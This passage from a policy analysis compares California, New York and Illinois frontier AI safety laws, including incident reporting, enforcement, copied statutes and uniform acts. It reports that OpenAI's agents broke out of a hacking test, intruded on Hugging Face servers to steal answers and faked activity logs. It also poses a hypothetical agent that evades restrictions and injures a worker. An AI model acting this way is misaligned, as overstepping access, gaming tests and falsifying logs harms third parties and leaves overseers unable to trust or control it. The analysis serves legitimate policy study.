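The states differ less in who can sue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law, allows only the attorney general to seek the law's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the section sets no penalty if they don't. California employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York divides enforcement between the new office and the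 attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Illinois does not let private citizens sue under its act. All three states elect their attorneys general, who set their own priorities, so the same violation could lead to a lawsuit in one state and a warning letter in another.

A hypothetical accident shows how the shared definition works with separate procedures. Suppose that in 2027 a chemical plant uses an AI agent built on a large developer's frontier model. The agent gets around its restrictions and opens a valve, burning a worker. The plant shuts the agent off, so nobody else is in danger. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1. Both California and New York define a critical safety incident to include loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury.

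| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report due, if both periods start at once | Tuesday, March 16 | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 |

Illinois would also require a report within 72 hours. If the agent were still running and could hurt someone else, the developer would have only 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, which in California could be the police or a public safety agency (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer might then have to contact four public bodies about the same incident.

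This is a nuisance for the developer, but hardly a patchwork. The simplest solution is to write one report by Thursday morning and send it to every state, which would in effect make New York's deadline the national one. The follow-up is harder to coordinate, because the developer may not know by Thursday why the agent misbehaved. California's officials might wait for a fuller account while New York's start asking for records. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would ease the problem of separate recipients, but each state would still interpret the reports for itself.

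### What the states had done by December 2026

Only California's law has been in force long enough to test. Anthropic published a framework for complying with it in December 2025, shortly before the duty began, and other large developers already had safety frameworks of some kind. Those documents may not meet the law's requirements. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

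The hearing concerned an incident at OpenAI that summer. During an internal test of hacking skills, the company's AI agents gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had allowed in.

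New York and Illinois copied the definition that Snow was applying, but their officials might not reach the same answer. One kind of critical safety incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) summarizes this as covering deception "outside of testing", which would exclude any deception during a test. But the clause, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives in full for New York, covers deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It therefore excludes only deception during an evaluation meant to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and an official could reasonably argue that the exclusion did not apply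 because the test was not designed to elicit faked logs. The deception would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and California may have found that it did not. If New York's office took the broader view of a similar event in 2027, the two states would be applying the same definition with opposite results.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,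 and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. These general laws existed long before frontier AI. If states police developers mainly through such laws, the similarity between their AI statutes will do less to create a common standard than it appears to.

Nobody outside California's state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. The state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymized totals until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's incident reports will be exempt from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. So outsiders will struggle to check whether the two states treat similar incidents alike.

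New York spent the autumn preparing for its act to take effect. Its oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September and opened a registration portal on November 10. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The state also launched a research center at Binghamton University that will help the office review companies' frameworks, with $55 million in funding according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. But neither New York's act nor Illinois's is in force yet, so neither state can penalize anyone under its new law.

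These preparations address part of a doubt that Phillips-Robins and Singer raised about their own argument, which was whether states had the capacity to enforce the laws. They observed that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the regular risk summaries could become a formality unless officials use them. New York is now building more specialized capacity than SB 53 gave California, which makes real enforcement more likely in New York but also makes the two states more likely to enforce the same words differently.

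### The choices that a copied text leaves open

Singer later led a longer study of how to put SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks remain uncertain, with public bodies checking what companies disclose. It also identifies several choices that California must make early and that will shape its approach for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. New York and Illinois, which borrowed the law's text, face the same choices.

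The statutes set numerical thresholds, but these don't fully settle who is covered. The compute count includes later training as well as the first training run, and companies often build on one another's models. If one developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another company uses 3 × 10^25 more to adapt it, the total passes the threshold although neither company passed it alone. Officials need to decide who must count which operations and what records they will accept as proof.

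Even when two laws list the same topics, how much detail a framework should give is a matter of judgment. On cybersecurity, one company might write that it protects model weights with industry-standard measures. Another might state how many employees can access the weights, how it would detect a theft and which attackers it expects to stop. New York's wording requires more detail than California's, so Morrison Foerster's description of the two frameworks as identical is a little too strong. A company can satisfy both states by writing the more detailed version. New York's office could specify by regulation how much detail is enough. In California, that might remain unsettled until the attorney general sued over a vague framework and a court ruled.

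Vague frameworks also weaken enforcement, because the main check on companies is that they must do what they have published. A company that promises only to run "appropriate" tests can hardly break its promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Illinois will have one from 2028, when its annual audits begin. The audits could lead developers to write more precise frameworks, which would also benefit people in California and New York, or to promise less, which would weaken the common standard in all three states.

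An office that receives ten incident reports a year can read each one closely, but an office that receives thousands must sort them into those that need action that day, those that need an expert and those that can wait. Companies will learn from its responses which incidents it treats as priorities. Within a year or two, two agencies that start from the same definition could give companies different ideas of which incidents matter.

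### Drift

A copied law is most like the original on the day it passes. After that, each legislature amends its own version, and the texts diverge unless the others make the same changes. This drift can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the common standard.

State laws that share a compute threshold could diverge when one state updates it. The Reason Foundation points out that as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss capable new models while still covering older, less efficient ones. If California responded by lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be regulated as a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois. If California instead raised the threshold to 10^27 to reduce companies' paperwork, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be exempt there but still covered in New York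 and Illinois, which would have become the stricter states without voting to change their laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation counts the states' speed as an advantage, since California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when members agree it needs updating. Speed helps each state keep its own law current, but it also gives state laws more chances to diverge. Insurance regulators limit this problem by making a state's accreditation depend on keeping up with certain model laws, but AI regulators have no equivalent.

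California is already preparing to change SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and his administration published its recommendations on November 18. They include safety standards set by the state, independent testing from training through deployment, and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing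 as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

New York and Illinois will therefore begin applying their versions of SB 53 in the same month that California may start to replace it. Newsom has also signed two bills on matters outside what the other two states copied from SB 53. One sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

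If California passes the new rules, the market might spread some of them. A developer that has to put a model through independent testing for California would probably release the same tested model everywhere. A power to order a shutdown would not spread this way, because New York's officials could not use California's power. The new rules might also cost companies far more than publishing a framework does, and the California effect is weaker when a rule is expensive. OpenAI's request for stronger safeguards suggests that at least one large developer would not resist every change, but it does not endorse a cap on self-improvement.

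### What would show the view right or wrong

If California amends SB 53 in 2027, the response of New York and Illinois will be the best test of whether states can maintain a common standard as well as copy one. They will have shown that they can if they adopt the main changes within their next two legislative sessions, or if New York's office reaches the same result by regulation. If they leave the 2025 text in place, the convergence of early 2026 will look like one-time copying.

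Companies' filings will give earlier evidence. They would support the view if developers published one framework for all three states and officials in each state accepted it. They would count against it if New York's office required its own format, extra topics or a separate supplement. The first disputed incident will also matter, particularly if, like the attack on Hugging Face, its treatment depends on how officials read an exception. One disagreement between agencies could be an error that they later correct, but repeated disagreements over the same clause would mean that the states apply different rules despite sharing a definition.

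Counting adoptions could overstate how far states are converging on a common standard. If Massachusetts passed its current bill, it would be the fourth state to enact California's current thresholds and deadlines. But if California had changed its own law by then, Massachusetts would be adopting a version that California had already replaced.

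## The view that copying settles on the weakest acceptable rule

The three state laws may match because legislators in each state saw merit in the same rule, or because SB 53 contains little that anyone able to block a bill would object to. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, who wrote the CSIS comparison, find real agreement among the states but describe the most widely accepted measures as "the minimum common denominator agreeable to stakeholders". This is usually called the lowest common denominator, a shared rule that contains only what the most reluctant participants would accept.

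Copying could lead to the weakest acceptable rule in three ways, which people often confuse. In a race to the bottom, states weaken their rules to attract companies. In selection by passage, bills with strict clauses fail, so later states have mostly mild laws to copy. In lock-in, sponsors stop asking for more than the first state enacted. Each has a different remedy. A federal minimum would end a race to the bottom, but it might not fix selection by passage, because a strict clause may be as hard to pass in Congress as in a state legislature. Lock-in could end as soon as the first state strengthened its own law.

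### Race to the bottom

A race to the bottom requires companies that can escape a rule by moving, and officials who would weaken the rule to keep them. Industry groups warn that companies will leave. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed would expose developers of publicly shared models to lawsuits over how other people use the models. It predicts that many such projects would have to "shut down or move out of state".

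Moving would not help a large developer much, because it would still have to follow New York's law for the models it offered there. The later laws don't fit a race either, since New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois added an audit, while states competing for companies should have undercut California. A race could still be under way among states that have no frontier AI law, if their governors think having none attracts companies. That would be hard to detect, since a state that decides against a law seldom records why.

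### Selection by passage

There is better evidence that strict clauses are lost before enactment. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its force after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Illinois then copied protections that mainly cover employees who manage serious risks, so a limit bargained over in Sacramento now applies to workers in Illinois without anyone having had to argue for it there.

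Caroli and Mehta see the same pattern in most of the bills they compare, which lose their most controversial provisions as they advance. The provisions that remain tend to resemble what large developers already do, so those companies have little reason to oppose them.

An invented example shows how fast selection can work. Suppose states consider 100 frontier AI bills, half of which require an outside audit. Bills with an audit pass 20 percent of the time, and bills without one pass 50 percent of the time. This produces 10 laws with an audit and 25 without, so audits appear in about 29 percent of the laws. Other states then write another 100 bills by copying these laws in proportion. If the passage rates stay the same, audits appear in about 14 percent of the second round of laws and 6 percent of the third. The share keeps falling even though opposition to audits never grows.

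The calculation is simpler with r, the number of laws that have an audit divided by the number that don't:

r(next round) = r(this round) × (passage rate with an audit ÷ passage rate without one)

Here each round multiplies r by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, so r falls from 1 among the original bills to 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 after one, two and three rounds.

Audit bills might pass more often once the first ones become law. A company that must already hire an auditor for one state pays little more to meet a similar duty in a second, so it may stop opposing the requirement. The table shows the share of new laws that require an audit if the passage rate for audit bills rises in this way and bills without an audit still pass half the time.

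| Passage rate for audit bills after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 40% | 29% | 24% | 20% |
| 60% | 29% | 32% | 37% |

Doubling the passage rate for audit bills to 40 percent slows the decline but does not stop it, because bills without an audit still pass more often. The share recovers only if audit bills become easier to pass than the others. However, the share may be the wrong measure, because one state's audit could give the public in every state a report on each large developer.

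The example also assumes that legislators copy only enacted laws, but the Illinois audit probably came from a draft that never became law in that form. If sponsors used such drafts to add an audit to a tenth of the bills that would otherwise lack one, the clause would never disappear. At the original passage rates, it would level off at about one in six bills and 7 percent of new laws. Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and one of them requires an audit, so there are far too few cases to estimate any of these rates.

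### Lock-in

Caroli and Mehta suggest that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". They observe that once California had set a benchmark, the bills in New York and Massachusetts moved rapidly toward it. New York is the more striking case because its legislature had already passed a stricter bill, and the governor then had it replaced with text based on California's.

But Governor Hochul may have insisted on a milder law anyway, with SB 53 only a convenient text for it. CCIA had asked her to veto the New York bill, and she had her own objection to its vague duties. Caroli and Mehta say only that the convergence "may" reflect lock-in. Elsewhere in their analysis, they attribute the similarity of frontier AI rules around the world to "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in each debate between 2023 and 2025. If the same companies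 object to the same clauses everywhere, the bills will end up alike even if no sponsor treats the first law as a limit.

The bills that sponsors proposed after SB 53 are a better test. The Massachusetts bill would require about the same as SB 53, as lock-in would predict. Illinois legislators sought more and got it. In California, lawmakers introduced a package of bills on December 7, 2026 that goes well beyond SB 53. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the Assure Act would also place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies.

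So if SB 53 did limit what California's legislators asked for, it did so for little more than a year. But these are still only bills, and opponents may strip out the strictest parts. That would be selection again, leaving New York and Illinois with a milder text to copy than the one California's lawmakers introduced.

### What the shared text leaves out

The most important omission is that none of the three laws requires a developer to withhold a model it finds dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic decided to give only selected organizations access to its Mythos model, and not to release it to the public, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Caroli and Mehta approve of the decision but note that no authority could have compelled it, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons.

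Federal officials used export controls that June to restrict access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. This shows that a government can sometimes act after a model exists. But export controls are a federal national security tool, so a state attorney general cannot use them against a company that releases a dangerous model.

SB 53 can indirectly restrain a release because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. A company that promises to pause only if its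 rivals take similar precautions can still release the model when they don't.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had created a durable alternative. The state laws are only a partial alternative, because they make companies keep promises that the companies write and can revise.

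### How good the companies' frameworks are

Since the laws let companies decide most of what goes into a framework, the public's protection depends heavily on how good the frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic's the highest at 34 percent and Cohere's the lowest at 8 percent.

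Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are partly expected. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, which includes who can stop a release and who checks that decision. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its commitment.

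The Future of Life Institute panel's more recent grades, from July 2026, are only somewhat more favorable. Among the five companies in the index that had published frameworks, grades for this part of their work ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. The panel found that the companies had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The grades average the opinions of a small panel chosen by an advocacy group, though the panel found many of the same faults as Stelling and colleagues.

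It is harder to say whether frameworks are getting better. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared each commitment across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and gave doubling the pace as an example. A later version dropped the number, while the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. But the companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in one revision by Meta. If these count as improvements, the frameworks gained slightly more than they lost.

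Most of the changes were also hard to find. When a company published an explanation of its revision, readers could not have identified 64 percent of the material changes from it. That figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning a change's general subject counts as disclosing it. Readers could not have identified 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

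SB 53 has not visibly helped with this. The unidentified share was 60 percent in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent afterward, although eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Whatever the exact percentages, SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list which commitments it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. This would be a small burden on companies, and if one state required the list, readers everywhere could use it.

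Most of the companies had published a framework before any state required one, so this evidence doesn't show that copying made the frameworks weak. But SB 53 lets companies publish weak frameworks, and New York and Illinois kept that freedom when they copied the law.

### The case for the milder rule

People who think copying produces the weakest acceptable rule tend to assume that the lost clauses were good ones. CCIA disputes this, objecting that New York's legislature wanted developers to prevent unreasonable risks "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is". Developers would also have had to predict what strangers might do with a model. The objection is serious, especially for models that anyone can download and alter, but it is not decisive, because courts have long judged whether people took reasonable care without a list of approved precautions. Still, courts work out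 what counts as reasonable over many cases, and the first developers to face the rule would have had no earlier cases to guide them.

CCIA's case against audits is weaker. The group says audits would impose inflexible costs without making anyone safer, but it doesn't estimate those costs. It also says the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies assess their own models. But according to CSIS, companies that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

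A shortage of qualified auditors would be a better reason to wait. California has started to address it with new laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), which the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Badly designed audit rules could make a shortage worse. Caroli and Mehta, who favor stronger rules overall, worry that Illinois could discourage independent researchers by making evaluators liable to penalties.

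A sponsor also has to consider whether a bill will pass, since a strict bill that fails protects nobody. With the invented passage rates used earlier, a bill with an audit is the better choice only if it would protect the public at least 2.5 times as well as a bill without one. That calculation covers only one legislative session. The sponsor should hold out for a stricter law if passing a mild one now would make the stricter one harder to pass later, and accept the mild one if it would make the stricter one easier to pass.

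Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect a mild law to help. They argue that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Their solution is disclosure, because it gives legislators evidence for the next law. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California will need to make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents.

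The first year partly supports their argument. California did move toward stricter rules, but the law's reporting duty did not cover one of the year's most alarming events, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Legislators learned about the attack from other sources and saw from it that the duty was too narrow.

Illinois is the clearest example of a copied rule getting stronger, because its legislators restored an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The Future of Life Institute panel considers the Illinois audits one of the few real ways to hold companies to account, but only if officials enforce them rigorously.

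### Whether later adopters expand or narrow a rule

Research on other policies does not show that copies generally get weaker. Glick and Hays (1991), in *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking*, used laws on living wills to study how a policy's content changes as it spreads. A living will records which treatments a person would refuse when dying. Hays (1996) studied the same question for other policies in *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations*. According to both studies, a state that adapts a law to its own needs may expand it or narrow it.

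The history of living wills somewhat resembles that of frontier AI laws. A Florida legislator proposed the first living-will law in 1967, and California's legislature rejected one in 1974 before passing the country's first in 1976, according to *Morality and Mortality*, a dissertation on laws about ending life support. Under California's cautious law, a living will fully bound doctors only if the patient signed it, or signed it again, at least 14 days after a diagnosis of terminal illness, by which time many patients were too sick to sign. This compromise did not set a permanent limit. Arkansas passed a law without the waiting period in 1977, though California kept its own until 1991.

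States may find it harder to move beyond the first compromise on frontier AI laws, because the same few companies lobby in every state and can raise the same objections each time. For the same reason, one company's change of mind, such as OpenAI's decision to back the Illinois bill, can matter in several states at once.

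## The view that a common standard needs a drafting body: uniform acts

States that copy a statute also copy its mistakes, and nobody is responsible for keeping the copies alike. People who favor deliberate drafting conclude that a common standard needs an author who works for all the states. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Uniform Law Commission, a body of more than 300 lawyers whom the states appoint to write statutes meant for every legislature to enact.

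The Uniform Law Commission began in 1892 amid an argument much like today's over AI. Conflicting state laws were getting in the way of commerce, and the founders feared that Congress would respond by taking over the subject, according to *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021). They hoped to make federal law unnecessary by getting the states to agree first.

Even critics of the commission grant that a central author has advantages. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, point out that part-time legislators may lack the expertise to draft a complex law. They may also lack the motive, since a legislator who spends months on a good text gets little reward when other states use it for free. When states share wording, a court in one can draw on rulings from another. The commission also attaches official comments to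 its acts. A comment on SB 53's definition of a safety incident might have settled whether deception during a hacking test counts.

### From proposal to statute

Bar associations, government bodies and industry groups can propose subjects for uniform acts. If a proposal looks promising, a study committee researches the existing law and asks interested groups whether they would support an act. The study committee then recommends whether to write one, and the commission's executive committee decides.

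A drafting committee of commissioners from several states then takes over, with a hired expert, usually a law professor, as the main author. The American Bar Association sends an adviser. Companies, consumer groups and anyone else interested may send observers, who can argue for changes at the meetings. The meetings are open to the public and the drafts are online, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page.

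The whole commission meets each July and debates drafts line by line. With some exceptions, a draft must be debated at two annual meetings, and it often changes a good deal between the first debate and the final vote. Each state's delegation casts one vote, and approval takes a majority of the states present and at least 20 votes. The commission counts the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands as states, so an act needs 27 votes when all 53 delegations are present. The 20-vote minimum matters only if 37 or fewer attend. Gary and Rosenberg say an act usually takes at least one year of study and two years of drafting.

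The vote does not make the act law. Commissioners must then try to have it introduced in their state's legislature, unless they think it unsuitable there. The legislature may pass it, rewrite it or ignore it without penalty.

### The record

Gary and Rosenberg count more than 300 uniform and model acts that the commission has approved, though the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200. Some of these acts have spread far more widely than others.

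| Act | Approved | States that enacted it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law | 1896 | All |
| Partnership Act | 1914 | All but Louisiana |
| Commercial Code | 1951 | All, at least in part |
| Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 | 49 by 2021 |
| Trust Code | 2000 | About two-thirds |
| Sales Act | 1906 | 34 by 1947 |
| Probate Code | 1969 | Fewer than half, in full |
| Computer Information Transactions Act | 1999 | 2 |
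| Marital Property Act | 1983 | 1 |
| Statute of Limitations Act | 1937 | None |

Kobayashi and Ribstein report that states have almost automatically passed revisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, bank payments and secured loans. But the acts that the commission wrote on its own have not, on average, spread widely.

Even with the commission's backing, the spread of a uniform act also depends on the ordinary causes of diffusion. Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States* used a statistical model to explain why 34 states enacted the sales act and the rest did not. Manufacturing interests, the example of neighboring states and transport links all affected adoption. Most of the states that did not enact it were in the South, which resisted legal unification and was less connected to the national transportation network.

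Legislatures also sometimes change uniform acts when they enact them. Gary and Rosenberg list 11 enactments of uniform acts or amendments in Wisconsin over the four legislative sessions from 2013 to 2020, and mark eight as having more than minor changes. Local lawyers often ask for the changes, for instance to keep an exception that existing state law allows. This evidence covers only one state, but the drafters of the Commercial Code were troubled by the extent of state changes.

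### Whether states pick the right acts

Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, asked whether states choose sensibly among the commission's proposals. They weighed the benefits and drawbacks of uniformity on each proposal's subject, then compared the results with what legislatures had adopted. Uniformity is most useful when people deal across state lines and have no time to look up the local law, as when a bank in one state handles a check from another. It is least useful when states are still learning from different rules, or when the parties can bargain over their own terms.

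States tended to adopt the proposals for which uniformity was efficient. But the commission also issued many for which uniformity was inefficient, and its influence got some of those enacted too. The finding depends on Ribstein and Kobayashi's judgment of where uniformity is efficient, which they made in the 1990s, when they could already see which acts had succeeded. Still, it suggests that legislatures correct many of the commission's errors, if only by not enacting its proposals.

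Under their test, there are reasons both for and against uniform law on frontier AI. Conflicting definitions would cost the few large developers money and protect nobody. But no state yet knows which safety duties work, and a single text would end the experiments from which states might learn this. Kobayashi and Ribstein object that the commission asks states to adopt whole acts, when often only some provisions need to match. By that reasoning, states would do well to share a definition of a frontier model and a form for reporting incidents, but keep setting their own audit rules.

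They also found that states can reach uniformity without a drafting body. Their example is the limited liability company, a kind of business whose owners are generally not personally responsible for its debts. States wrote their own statutes for it, and *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1995) reports that these became substantially alike where uniformity was worth having. The commission's own act came late, after Wisconsin had already legislated. Wisconsin's lawyers had preferred a prototype from the American Bar Association to the circulating drafts of the uniform act. Over the period the paper covers, the bar association's text produced more uniformity than the commission's did.

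SB 53 has so far spread in a similar way, from one legislature to two others with no central author. The comparison is limited because states had years of experience with limited liability companies, and a business could choose which state to organize in, whereas a frontier developer cannot choose its safety law so freely.

### How the commission's structure affects its drafts

In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz and Scott treat the commission as a legislature, and ask what its members want and what its procedures let them do. Lawyers often treat it as a panel of neutral experts. The study also covers the American Law Institute, a private society of lawyers, judges and scholars that wrote the Commercial Code jointly with the commission.

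Commissioners are unpaid, they have few resources for checking what lobbyists tell them, and they want states to enact their work. Schwartz and Scott argue that a body like this will usually reject major reform. Where interest groups compete, or none dominates, the body will tend to keep the existing law or write vague rules that leave the hard decisions to judges. Where one group dominates, the body will write precise rules that usually favor that group. Kobayashi and Ribstein compare precise rules to a speed limit and vague ones to a duty to drive carefully. They cite the Commercial Code's clear rules on bank payments and secured loans, which suit banks and finance companies, and its sales rules, which rely on terms such as "good faith" and "reasonableness".

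Schwartz and Scott hold these conclusions tentatively, describing their evidence as largely "anecdote and impression" from business law. They also exempt technical subjects on which people share the same values and no one stands to lose much, but frontier safety is not such a subject. A few developers know far more about the models than a committee of volunteer lawyers could, so if they agreed on what they wanted, the commission might well write it into precise rules. If safety groups and smaller companies opposed them effectively, a vague duty would be more likely. California's legislature also faced lobbying, and it passed a law that lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. The argument is therefore a reason not to assume that the commission would do better than a legislature, but it gives no reason to think that it would do worse.

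### Two acts on electronic commerce

In 1999 the commission issued two acts to deal with the internet. Almost every state has enacted one of them, but very few enacted the other.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) bars anyone from denying legal effect to a record or signature solely because it is electronic. California enacted it first, and 23 states had passed all or part of it by the time of an American Corporate Counsel Association survey (2001). In June 2021, Illinois became the 49th state to adopt it, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021), leaving only New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures. The enacted versions vary, and California's exempts many more kinds of transaction than the official text does.

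Congress helped UETA spread. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid in interstate commerce, but it let states replace the main federal rule with state law. According to slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter, preserved in an Alaska bill file, a state could either enact the official text of UETA or pass a different law that was consistent with E-SIGN, did not favor a particular technology and, if it came after E-SIGN, referred to the federal act by name.

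The consequences for a state that enacted UETA with its own changes were less clear. The slides list four possible readings. Under the harshest, a state that made any change would lose its whole exemption, while under a milder one only the change itself would be invalid. A cautious legislator therefore had a good reason to enact the text unchanged. States that had written their own signature laws instead also took a risk. DLA Piper (2019) warned that federal law might displace the laws of Illinois, New York and Washington wherever they conflicted with it. Washington adopted UETA in 2020 and Illinois in 2021.

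E-SIGN did not require states to copy the official text. If a state did nothing, the federal rule applied, and electronic signatures were still valid there for most business. Congress offered states a safe way to keep control of the subject by adopting the official text, and it could make this offer partly because that text already existed. This supports having a drafting body, although Congress can also point to one state's rules, as it did with California's car standards.

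The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, covered contracts for software and digital information. At the time, buyers often found the license inside the box, after they had paid. UCITA would have made such a license binding if the buyer agreed to it by opening the package or starting to use the program, and buyers who refused would have had a right to a refund. It would also have let sellers enforce a license electronically under some conditions.

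The commission and the American Law Institute had planned this as a new part of the Commercial Code. Consumer groups, librarians, the Federal Trade Commission and the trade associations of film studios, record companies, broadcasters and newspapers criticized the drafts. Critics thought the rules gave software companies too much power over their customers and interfered with federal copyright law. Large businesses objected as buyers, because any one of thousands of employees might accept a license by clicking. In April 1999 the institute and the commission abandoned the plan to put the rules in the code, and the commission went ahead with a separate act that July.

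Kobayashi and Ribstein thought the critics exaggerated. In their view, enough software buyers were well informed to keep sellers from imposing bad terms, and a federal appeals court had already upheld a license of this kind. But they doubted that many states would pass the act without the Commercial Code's name on it. Their earlier research seemed to suggest the opposite, since uniformity is usually beneficial for routine sales.

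The doubts about the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) proved right. Virginia and Maryland had enacted it by April 2000, and Virginia wanted to be first so that it would look friendly to e-commerce, according to FindLaw's *Enactment of UCITA in Virginia*. No other state enacted it, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*.

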